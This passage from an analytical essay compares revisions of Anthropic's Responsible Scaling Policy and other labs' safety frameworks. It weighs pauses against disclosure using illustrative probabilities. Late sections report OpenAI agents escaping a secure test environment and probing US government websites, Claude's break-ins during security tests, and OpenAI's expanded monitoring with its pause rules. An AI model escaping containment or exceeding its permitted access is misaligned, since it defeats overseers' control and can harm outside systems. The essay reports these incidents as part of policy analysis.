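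The rewrite also removes the higher safety levels, though Anthropic had never defined them in detail. Zvi Mowshowitz notes a less conspicuous change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which is that Anthropic no longer has to maintain procedures for a pause or rehearse one. He worries that a company unprepared for a pause will not even consider one. The 2024 rewrite had already removed the promise to plan Anthropic's finances for a pause, so the 2026 policy requires neither a pause nor preparations for one.

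### Reports, goals and reviewers

In return, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every public model and any internal model that poses significant additional risks, including at least those Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and say whether it meets its own recommendations to the industry. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it considers a model dangerous in absolute terms, it must say so, even when rivals' models are just as dangerous.

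This is a large improvement on version 2.2, which required only public summaries when Anthropic released a model. If Anthropic starts using a significantly riskier model internally, it must now publish a discussion of it within 30 days. Most of its staff can also now read the full report instead of summaries. The first report was 104 pages long, according to Mowshowitz.

The second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals with dates. For instance, Anthropic wants its internal testers to find more ways around its safeguards by January 2027 than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals, including the launch of the moonshot projects. The launch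 goal took less than six weeks to meet, and launching a project is much easier than making it succeed. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones, which is how a roadmap should work.

External review is the weakest of the additions. Version 3.0 requires it only if a report covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms. Anthropic sends them the report up to a week after the board receives it and asks for comments within 30 days, so the board may wait 37 days for the review. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will already have approved the report. Karnofsky admits that the threshold for review should ideally be lower, and says that Anthropic is trying out reviews that the policy does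 not yet require.

Anthropic's promise to maintain ASL-3 protections is modest but firm. The 2024 footnote no longer applies to those protections, so protection rose slightly for the models the company already had.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky defends the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post that gives his own views, not Anthropic's. He had pushed for the change for about a year. He attributes it mainly to flaws in the old design, rather than to a recent rise in danger or new disappointment about regulation.

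**One company's pause may not lower the total risk.** Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind Anthropic would see a pause as an opportunity, and that it would help them raise money and recruit. He also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low, but nine months later, even after a well-funded randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and expects it to last a long time. A company that paused in this zone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

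The earlier example of five developers, each adding a 2% chance of catastrophe, shows how large an effect this premise requires. If one of them stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from about 9.6% to 1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%. To cancel this benefit, the pause would have to raise the risk from each of the other four from 2% to about 2.5%. If the developer that stopped was more careful and had added only 1%, a rise to about 2.25% would be enough. Such an increase is possible if Anthropic's research and example restrain the others, but Karnofsky does not show that the effect is this large.

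Williams and Freund accept that there is a collective action problem, but think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted others to act. Another objection is that the 2024 footnote already dealt with careless rivals. Mowshowitz complains in his first post on the rewrite that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first. Appendix A still requires a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, but not if its lead is small or uncertain. The premise supports an exception for dangerous rivals much better than removing the rule.

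**Triggers with severe consequences discourage a company from admitting that it has crossed a threshold.** Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure himself. A Risk Report with no automatic consequences should be easier to write honestly.

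This is the most persuasive part of his case, because it comes from someone who took part in the assessments and had no obvious reason to volunteer it. But the same evidence could instead support having someone else judge a company's models, if the company cannot be trusted to do so when an unfavorable result would be expensive. Mowshowitz cites a similar objection from the LessWrong commenter aysja, who argues that a company unable to trust its own measurements has shown the limits of self-government. Version 3.0 also does not remove the pressure entirely, since a finding that a model is "highly capable" can still lead to external review or a delay. Anthropic would also have commercial reasons to avoid describing its own product as a catastrophic risk.

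**Some of the promised security is not achievable.** Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to protect model weights against states by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would amount to a pause.

Anthropic supports this premise with a RAND report that describes SL5 as "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 standard with SL4, one step lower. Version 2.2 set ASL-4 as the minimum for the AI research threshold, though it said that more might be needed. The RAND quotation therefore does not show that Anthropic could not have met that minimum, and for SL4 the premise depends on Karnofsky's judgement. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, lends that judgement some support even though he is one of Anthropic's sharpest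 critics. He writes in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had told Anthropic employees for years that security against states was out of reach, and that they had dismissed his view.

Even if the security safeguards are impossible, that does not by itself justify withdrawing the promise. The old policy clearly required Anthropic to stop until that changed. To reject that requirement, Karnofsky has to rely on a separate premise, that a pause by one company would not help.

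Karnofsky also argues that a company works harder towards goals it can reach, just as a runner in a 5K race does better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. His main example is the effort that made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks. But Anthropic made that effort under the old policy, when ASL-3 was a condition of training and releasing models. Karnofsky replies that most of the motivation came from a public goal that leaders supported, and that the fear of embarrassment will remain, but he calls this an open question. The example fits both explanations, so it cannot show that the goals will work as well without the condition.

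### The dispute over how firm the promise was

Most critics of the rewrite do not ask Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objects to how Anthropic's employees had presented it. He reports that they told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from states.

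Habryka's main written example is an exchange with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. When someone complained that the first RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger now says he was describing what the policy required, not predicting that it would never change. Habryka compares this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy and shares them.

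People outside the company had also understood the policy as a promise to stop. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute describes it this way in the institute's *Anthropic Loosens Safety Pledge to Compete With Its AI Peers*, and Futurism calls the promise Anthropic's core safety commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he did not consider the change a U-turn.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Karnofsky points to the company's right to amend the policy and to its exception for rivals, but he concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, another employee, went further, telling critics that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 reflects. He said that this showed poor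 judgement and that he had contributed to it, but he still considers version 3.0 the better policy.

The baseline for a non-regression test is the policy's text, whatever employees said about it. That text was conditional and Anthropic could amend it, but the promise in it still became weaker. The employees' remarks matter more for assessing the harm done by the change. People who chose employers or supported voluntary rules because of the old promise cannot undo those decisions, and they have less reason to believe the next promise. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise, but refuses to call anything in version 3.0 a commitment.

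### Can disclosure replace a duty to act?

Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and invoked the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly and added something in return. They prefer the last option, partly because relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They were also less troubled than others by the loss of the pause because they had never thought a pause likely. But they believe the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for safety work or a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own results.

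Their judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how to weigh a report against a pause. A pause reduces risk directly for as long as it lasts, while a report reduces risk only if it leads someone to act. That person might be an employee, board member, customer or legislator who reads it, or an executive who would rather fix a problem than describe it in public.

There is some evidence that this last mechanism works. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues wanted to relax the ASL-3 safeguards, people often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next report. But those safeguards already existed and cost relatively little. It is less clear that having to explain a decision in a report would stop Anthropic from releasing a model worth billions.

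Anthropic's reasoning also weakens the case for disclosure. The company withdrew its promise to pause partly because governments had been slow to act and ambiguous test results had not persuaded outsiders. A Risk Report goes to the same governments and contains the same ambiguous results. If these conditions make a pause ineffective as a warning, they should make a report even less effective. Chris Painter of METR, who welcomes the emphasis on transparent reporting, told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Williams and Freund also find the reports broadly consistent with what Californian and European rules already expect companies to provide, so some of the information is not new to regulators.

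Some invented numbers make the exchange easier to see. Suppose a model becomes dangerous. Under the old policy, there is a 50% chance that Anthropic admits this in time, and it then has to stop. Under the new one, there is a 90% chance that a Risk Report admits it, because admitting it costs less. If someone acts on the report with probability *a*, and this protects people as well as a pause would have, the new policy is better when

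0.9*a* > 0.5, or *a* > 56%.

For a reader who thinks Anthropic would have kept its promise one time in five, *a* needs to exceed only 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 11%. This explains much of the disagreement, because people who never believed in the pause think little was lost when it was withdrawn. But the test compares what the texts require, and it would be odd for a revision to pass because nobody trusted the earlier version. The exception for rivals does count, because it was part of the text. If it had released Anthropic from the duty to pause in 30% of cases, the old policy would have led to a pause only 35% of the time, and *a* would have to exceed 39%.

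### What a pass would require

To pass the overall reading, the revision's disclosures would have to protect people from the most capable models about as well as the old duties did. One condition is that Karnofsky is right about candour, so that Anthropic is willing to write that a model poses a high absolute risk even when the model is commercially important. Outsiders can only partly check this, because a report that finds low risk may be honest or evasive.

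The information would also have to arrive early enough to change a decision. Mowshowitz objects that version 3.0 has no gate before deployment. Executives do approve releases, and Anthropic must publish a discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model, but approval is not tied to any stated level of risk. A full report and the external review may come months after release.

Someone with the power to stop the model would also have to use that power. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could stop it when a report relies heavily on marginal risk, because they must approve such reports. In other cases, they receive the report only after the executives have approved it. A law that let a regulator act on the reports would do the most to meet this condition, but neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky expected one soon.

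The rewrite could also pass the test for security alone if the moonshot projects protect model weights against states before a model reaches the AI research threshold, since the missing requirement would then have made no difference to security. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in its roadmap, considers automated research possible as early as the beginning of 2027, which leaves less than a year for work that Karnofsky thinks would normally take much longer. Better security would also not protect against a misaligned model that Anthropic runs itself.

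### Verdicts on the 2026 rewrite

The revision fails the clause-by-clause reading for two reasons, either of which would be enough. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards, and it removed the requirement for security against states at the AI research threshold.

On the overall reading, the result is mixed. The revision is probably a small gain for the models Anthropic had in early 2026, because the existing safeguards stayed in place, the exception for rivals no longer applied to those models, and the public learned more about them. For much more capable models, it is probably a substantial loss, because the new text replaces duties to act with duties to explain. A reader who cares mainly about catastrophes from future models, the main reason for such a policy, should give the loss more weight.

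The revision also fails the test on the justified reading, although its main change was explained more fully than any earlier weakening. Anthropic's reasons support an exception for careless rivals and more realistic security goals. They do not show that it had to give up the written case on misalignment or the duty to pause when it reaches a threshold first with a narrow lead. Anthropic gave no reason for removing nuclear weapons from the framework or for dropping its preparations for a pause, which it could have kept without promising to use them.

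## Small amendments and the choice of baseline

Anthropic has amended its policy six times, not counting its two rewrites, and describes versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.1 as minor. A strict clause-by-clause comparison treats a narrowed footnote the same as a withdrawn promise to pause, so a usable test needs a rule for ignoring trivial losses. But a developer can then lower protection a long way in steps that are each small enough to ignore. Whether a reader notices the total loss depends on which earlier version is used as the baseline.

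### When a loss is large enough to matter

Auditors call an error in a company's accounts material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on those accounts. By analogy, weakening a commitment is material if it could change what a developer has to do, or what other people learn, in a plausible situation. The length of the amendment and the developer's label for it do not determine whether the weakening is material.

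Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required ASL-3 security to address "most insider risk", except from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) changed one footnote, so that the standard covers only "basic" insider risk and excludes all sophisticated insiders. An insider counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not require protection against the employees who could steal the weights most easily.

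Anthropic argues that theft by employees hardly affects the risks that ASL-3 is meant to address. It says that weapons built by novices become a serious danger when many people can use a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. In automated AI research, its main worry is that models will sabotage work inside the company. But even if few employees could steal the weights, one who posted them online would let anyone with the hardware run the model without filters, and Anthropic could not patch the leak as it can patch a jailbreak. The loss of protection is therefore material, even if such thefts are rare.

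The change took effect on 14 May 2025, when all of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2. Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month, at most 17 days after it had narrowed the standard. It may have been correcting a mistake before the standard applied to any model, or lowering a requirement it could not meet in time. Anthropic did not mention any such difficulty in its stated reason, and the dates fit both explanations. Anthropic's later promise to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as robust uses this narrower standard as its baseline.

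### How small losses add up

If a reader ignores any revision that removes less than 10% of a framework's protection, a developer that removes 8% each time will never fail the test. After eight revisions, as many as Anthropic has made, about 51% of the original protection (0.92^8) is left. Nobody can measure protection this precisely, but any fixed tolerance has the same flaw if the reader compares each version only with the one before.

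Anthropic avoided this flaw in its rules for testing models. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, a model needed a full assessment if its effective compute reached four times that of the last fully assessed model. If each of the next three models had 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would have 1.7³ ≈ 4.9 times that of the assessed model and would need a full assessment, even though no single step came close to fourfold. A non-regression test can likewise carry small losses forward until their total is material.

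Losses in different clauses can also combine. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required a Risk Report to cover any internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of the public models, including risks from chemical and biological weapons. In *Version 3.1* (2026), the comparison is with models in earlier reports, so a report can leave out an internal model no riskier than one already reported. In *Version 3.4* (2026), only risks from misalignment and automated research count, and they must "significantly exceed" those already covered. The changelog does not mention the removal of weapons risks.

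This is plausibly defensible, since outsiders cannot misuse an unreleased model unless someone steals it. But Anthropic had excluded insiders with access from its security standard, arguing that jailbreaks were a likelier route to misuse than theft. Outsiders cannot jailbreak an unreleased model, so theft becomes the main route. If such a model were unusually good at designing biological weapons, the policy would guarantee neither protection against an employee with access nor a public account of the danger. Neither amendment would have created this gap alone.

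### Three possible baselines

The previous version is the easiest baseline because Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most amendments. Comparing adjacent versions shows what each revision changed, but it misses gradual decline. A reader who relies on the changelog can also get the date of a loss wrong.

Version 2.1 is an example. In its changelog, Anthropic announced that it would drop its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It argued that capability thresholds do not come in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. However, the old commitment came from the 2023 policy, and version 2.0 had already replaced it with a commitment to add thresholds for ASL-4 and assess models against them before deploying any model that needed ASL-3.

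Version 2.1 keeps nearly the same duty and adds a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes, so it loses very little compared with version 2.0. Compared with version 1.0, it loses the main benefit of deciding in advance, which is that a developer sets the limit before it knows which model must stay below it. Williams and Freund write that the main elements of the first policy carried through to version 2.2. That is true of the headline commitments, but comparing only those commitments cannot reveal a change like this one.

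The first version is a better baseline for detecting gradual decline. If the 2023 policy did not cover a subject, the earliest version that did can serve as the baseline for that subject. However, a developer can withdraw anything it added after the baseline version without failing the test.

Access to internal reports shows the problem, because the rule in version 3.4 is weaker than the one in version 3.0 but stronger than the one in version 2.0. Version 2.0 gave most staff with regular clearance only summaries, and version 3.0 gave all of them the full, unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.4 guarantees the unredacted reports to only 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance get copies with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some information is too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows.

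Because the minimum is a fixed number, the guaranteed share of readers will shrink as Anthropic grows. In a company of 2,000 people, 200 is 10%, and in a company of 5,000, it is 4%. This matters because Anthropic relies on these readers to object if the public version leaves out something important. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of noticing an omission and objecting, the chance that at least one of 200 does so is

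1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%,

compared with near certainty for 2,000 readers. If each has only a 0.1% chance, the figures are 18% and 86%. The loss is therefore small if employees object readily and large if they seldom do. Anthropic also chooses who the 200 are.

Using **the strictest text ever in force on each point** as the baseline reveals both gradual decline and the withdrawal of earlier gains. Of the three baselines, it is the closest to Prieur's principle, which protects the level already reached, whereas Britain's Levelling-up Act uses a fixed date. But it combines clauses that no developer ever had in force together, such as the three-monthly tests of 2023 and the public Risk Reports of 2026. It also makes every stricter commitment permanent, even one adopted as an experiment, which could discourage developers from experimenting. It therefore works better as a record of what has been lost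 than as a standard for faulting the latest revision.

### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that can automate AI research more often than any other. Since 2026, this threshold has also defined the "highly capable" models to which Anthropic's duties to delay and mandatory external review apply. Changing it therefore changes the scope of those requirements, even if their wording stays the same.

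Version 2.0 set two alternative conditions. A model had to be able either to do a junior researcher's whole job or to produce two average years' growth in effective compute in one year. Average growth was 35-fold a year, so two years' growth is about 1,200-fold (35²).

**Version 2.1** split these conditions into two thresholds without changing the abilities they described, so a given model was as likely as before to reach one of them. Anthropic now firmly required security against state-level theft for the acceleration threshold. For the junior researcher threshold, it required a written case on misalignment but no longer expected to need more than ASL-3 security. The split also made it easier to remove one threshold and keep the other.

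Version 3.0 did this by dropping the junior researcher threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach that threshold, but had also written that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic kept only the acceleration test, which a model now met if it could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. The change made most models less likely to qualify.

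Version 3.1 settled an ambiguity in that test. Readers had pointed out that it could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the overall rate and gave an example in which computation and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for ninefold progress in total. Doubling that rate means 81-fold progress in a year. If twice the productivity doubled only the rate of algorithmic progress, the total would be 3 × 3² = 27-fold. The clarification therefore excluded models that would qualify only under the productivity interpretation, which is more protective.

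Version 3.1 also replaced the fixed 2018–2024 rate with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. This makes the threshold easier to reach if ordinary progress has slowed and harder if it has sped up. Anthropic added a second way to reach the threshold, the ability to replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost.

Version 3.4 requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate expected without AI's help and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without that help. Continuing the trend must also seem "likely" to lead to further acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". Both changes make the threshold harder to reach.

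The table applies each version to four invented models. It assumes that the fastest earlier growth was 35-fold a year and that further acceleration seems likely.

| Invented model | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: can do a junior researcher's whole job, but does not speed up progress | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| B: cannot do that whole job, but raises yearly growth from 10-fold to 150-fold | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
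| C: raises yearly growth from 35-fold to 1,300-fold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at four times the cost | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Likelihood of triggering, compared with the version before | | Same | Mostly lower | Depends on the model | Lower |

Model B qualifies under version 3.1 because 150-fold growth exceeds 10² = 100. Version 3.4 also requires growth above 35² ≈ 1,200, so B no longer qualifies. Anthropic explains that it did not want the threshold to apply when overall progress is constant or slowing and AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, since such a trend might continue. That is a fair reason to exclude a model that keeps growth at 35-fold, but it does not explain why B is excluded, because B raises the rate of progress about 40% above the previous record (ln 150 ÷ ln 35 ≈ 1.4). Requiring a model to beat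 the record, rather than double it, would have addressed Anthropic's concern.

Between versions 3.1 and 3.4, the threshold changed only by a technical adjustment that affects unusual cases like B, but its coverage shrank much more between versions 2.0 and 3.4. Almost any model that reaches the threshold in version 3.4 would also have reached the one in version 2.0, but a model that can do a junior researcher's whole job no longer qualifies on that basis. Most of this reduction came from the 2026 rewrite. The small amendments before and after it also mattered, because version 2.1 separated out the part that Anthropic later removed, and version 3.4 undid some of what version 3.1 had added.

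### Other changes in 2026

Version 3.1 also changed the internal review of Risk Reports. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promised comments from "separate internal reviewers", but it now promises only to solicit "comprehensive internal feedback", which need not come from a separate group. Anthropic also added that it would "strongly consider" a pause even where the policy does not require one. This adds little protection, because Anthropic was always free to pause.

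Version 3.2 is the clearest improvement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now require an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, even if the report does not cover a highly capable model. Anthropic now needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the Trust. It must also brief the Trust regularly. The review may be private, so the public may not see the result.

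The revised weapons threshold in version 3.3 is harder to judge. The old threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one also covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19. But the model must now be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could complete the whole process from design to deployment. A model that greatly helps with design but not with dissemination could have met the old threshold and would miss the new one. Anthropic says the revision tracks the threat more closely, which may be true, but coverage has narrowed for models that give partial help with the most destructive weapons.

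### Verdicts under the three baselines

If the test compared whole documents, every version since 3.0 would fail against the first and strictest texts because of what the rewrite removed. The table therefore covers only the points each amendment changed. It applies the clause-by-clause reading and leaves out immaterial losses. For versions 3.2 and 3.3, the points come from Anthropic's list of changes.

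| Amendment | Previous version | First text on the point | Strictest text on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1: next-level tests and new thresholds | Passes narrowly | Fails | Fails |
| 2.2: insiders | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3.1: AI research threshold and internal review | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3.2: powers of the Trust | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3.3: novel weapons threshold | Fails | Fails | Fails |
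| 3.4: AI research threshold | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3.4: access to unredacted reports | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Version 2.1 passes the test against its predecessor only if dropping the expectation of stronger security for a junior-level AI researcher is immaterial. The change does seem immaterial, because the expectation was never a duty. Version 3.3 fails against the first text on novel weapons, which appeared in version 2.1, because that text did not require the weapon to be as destructive as COVID-19.

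## Written commitments and actual safeguards

The verdicts so far compare documents, but people's safety depends on what developers do. A developer can weaken its framework without changing its practices, or keep a strict framework and ignore it. In November 2026, for instance, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic held back new advanced models.

A revision can weaken safeguards already in use or safeguards promised for later models. It can also give the developer more discretion to do less without amending the text again. Most of the disputed revisions, though not all, did not change the safeguards in use. Defenders of a revision often make this point, as Williams and Freund do for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

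### Which safeguards fell when the texts changed

In the case of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, the claim holds for security and misuse filters. The possible exception is the exercises for a pause. If Anthropic had been holding them, the rewrite allowed it to stop.

The 2024 rewrite affected more of Anthropic's daily work because it changed two rules that already applied to models on sale. It doubled the interval between tests and dropped the requirement to monitor for people copying a model through mass queries. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic then tested less often or stopped monitoring. Anthropic's actual security presumably improved when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, although it had just narrowed its rule on insiders.

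OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework is the clearest counterexample, because it ended tests that the company had been running. But if Stein-Perlman is right that OpenAI had ignored its commitment to outside audits, deleting that commitment changed nothing in practice.

The claim holds for Google DeepMind mainly because the company had probably never applied much of what it removed from its first framework. It had planned to implement that framework by early 2025 and replaced it on 4 February of that year.

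| Revision | Safeguards in use | Promised safeguards | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Less frequent testing required | Triggers for autonomy and cyberattacks removed | Wider |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No loss | Less protection against insiders | Little change |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion tests stopped | Bar on releasing highly persuasive models removed | Wider |
| Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 | No known loss | Thresholds for autonomy and automated cyberattacks removed | Wider |
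| Anthropic, February 2026 | No loss, except perhaps pause exercises | Pause and security against states withdrawn | Wider |

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its internal work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause at that threshold. The pause is therefore evidence that a written rule can work.

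Other measures went beyond the text. Immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided whether each workload could safely resume. For two weeks, it suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had done this because its standards had to stay ahead of the risks of developing and testing models internally.

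OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had previously focused on the runs it considered most dangerous. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI described these rules in a blog post, where it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It thus strengthened its actual safeguards without changing the framework.

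On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly while searching federal government websites. Within hours it paused the training of its latest models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents had escaped from a secure test environment again the previous weekend, and that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The large training run had restarted about three weeks before that escape.

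A comparison of conduct in early September would have recorded a clear gain, because OpenAI had added expensive safeguards that no document required. The comparison would have correctly measured OpenAI's effort, but not whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI's own judgement that it was safe to resume turned out to be too optimistic.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also did more than its policy required after rewriting it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company held back general access to its Mythos-class models until June 2026. The policy then in force required such a delay only in the two cases set out in Appendix A.

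The larger step came on 30 November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it.

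The company has also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

The two stated purposes match two duties that the February rewrite had withdrawn: security against states and the written case on misalignment. In November, Anthropic stopped in order to work on both subjects, though it was not obliged to.

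Anthropic still did much less than the old text could have required. The old duty would have lasted until the security was ready, which Karnofsky thought might take years, and even one year is nearly nine times as long as six weeks. The new delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied, and it has not tied the delay to any capability threshold.

Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes a longer period for the industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, it can end them without publishing a new version of its policy, and a test that compares versions would not detect that they had started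 or ended.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026, before these measures were public, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published nine criticisms of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises them and reprints Amodei's answer.

Two of the nine items concern written commitments. Calvin objected that Anthropic, in its 2026 rewrite, abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give adequate assurance about risk. He also objected that the separate document Anthropic wrote for its legal duties contains no binding commitments about the models it uses internally. Four items concern speed, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. The remaining three concern Anthropic's dealings with government and its public statements, such as a letter to Congress that attributed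 Claude's break-ins during security tests to a faulty configuration.

Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled those last three better. He called the four items on speed ordinary business and defended both changes to the documents as necessary for flexibility. His main answer was that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, delayed Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China and put unusually strict biological safeguards on its models. He argued that these commercially costly choices far outweigh Calvin's examples.

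Most of this list does not answer the criticism of the rewrite. Anthropic's policy required strong biological safeguards both before and after February 2026, so applying them shows that the company keeps a commitment still in force, but not what it does after a commitment is removed. The Mythos delay is better evidence because no general rule required it. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were expensive, but thinks that other legitimate considerations compelled several of them, in ways not always visible to the public. If he is right, outsiders may credit a company's values for a delay that had another cause.

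Amodei also relies on what he calls the race to the top, where rivals copy a responsible company's practices. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in it. Practices could plausibly spread this way without any written rule. But people who choose an employer for a practice expect it to last, and the old promise to pause had helped attract people. The mechanism weakens if recruits learn that such practices can lapse.

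### What a voluntary pause shows

A pause is good evidence about a company's present priorities, particularly if the company gives up a lot by pausing. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

The stock market's reaction complicates this. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, and its shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement. Suppose an observer considers it equally likely that a company puts safety first or sales first. A company of the first type would announce such a pause 80% of the time and one of the second type 20% of the time. After the announcement, the chance that the company puts safety first is

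0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If investors reward pauses, a company that puts sales first might announce one 60% of the time, which would lower the result to about 57%. A single morning's share price is weak evidence that they do, because the same essay contained other news, but it is still a reason not to see the pause as a pure sacrifice.

The pause is also evidence about how much Anthropic's withdrawn promise had mattered. A promise matters only to the extent that it changes what a company does. If Anthropic would pause in 80% of dangerous cases with the promise and 20% without it, withdrawing the promise lowers the chance of a pause by 60 percentage points. If it would pause in 60% of cases without the promise, the drop is only 20 points. The events of November are a reason to move towards the smaller figure, but not to conclude that the promise made no difference. They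 also provide little evidence about the hardest case, in which a finished model is worth billions and a rival is about to release its own.

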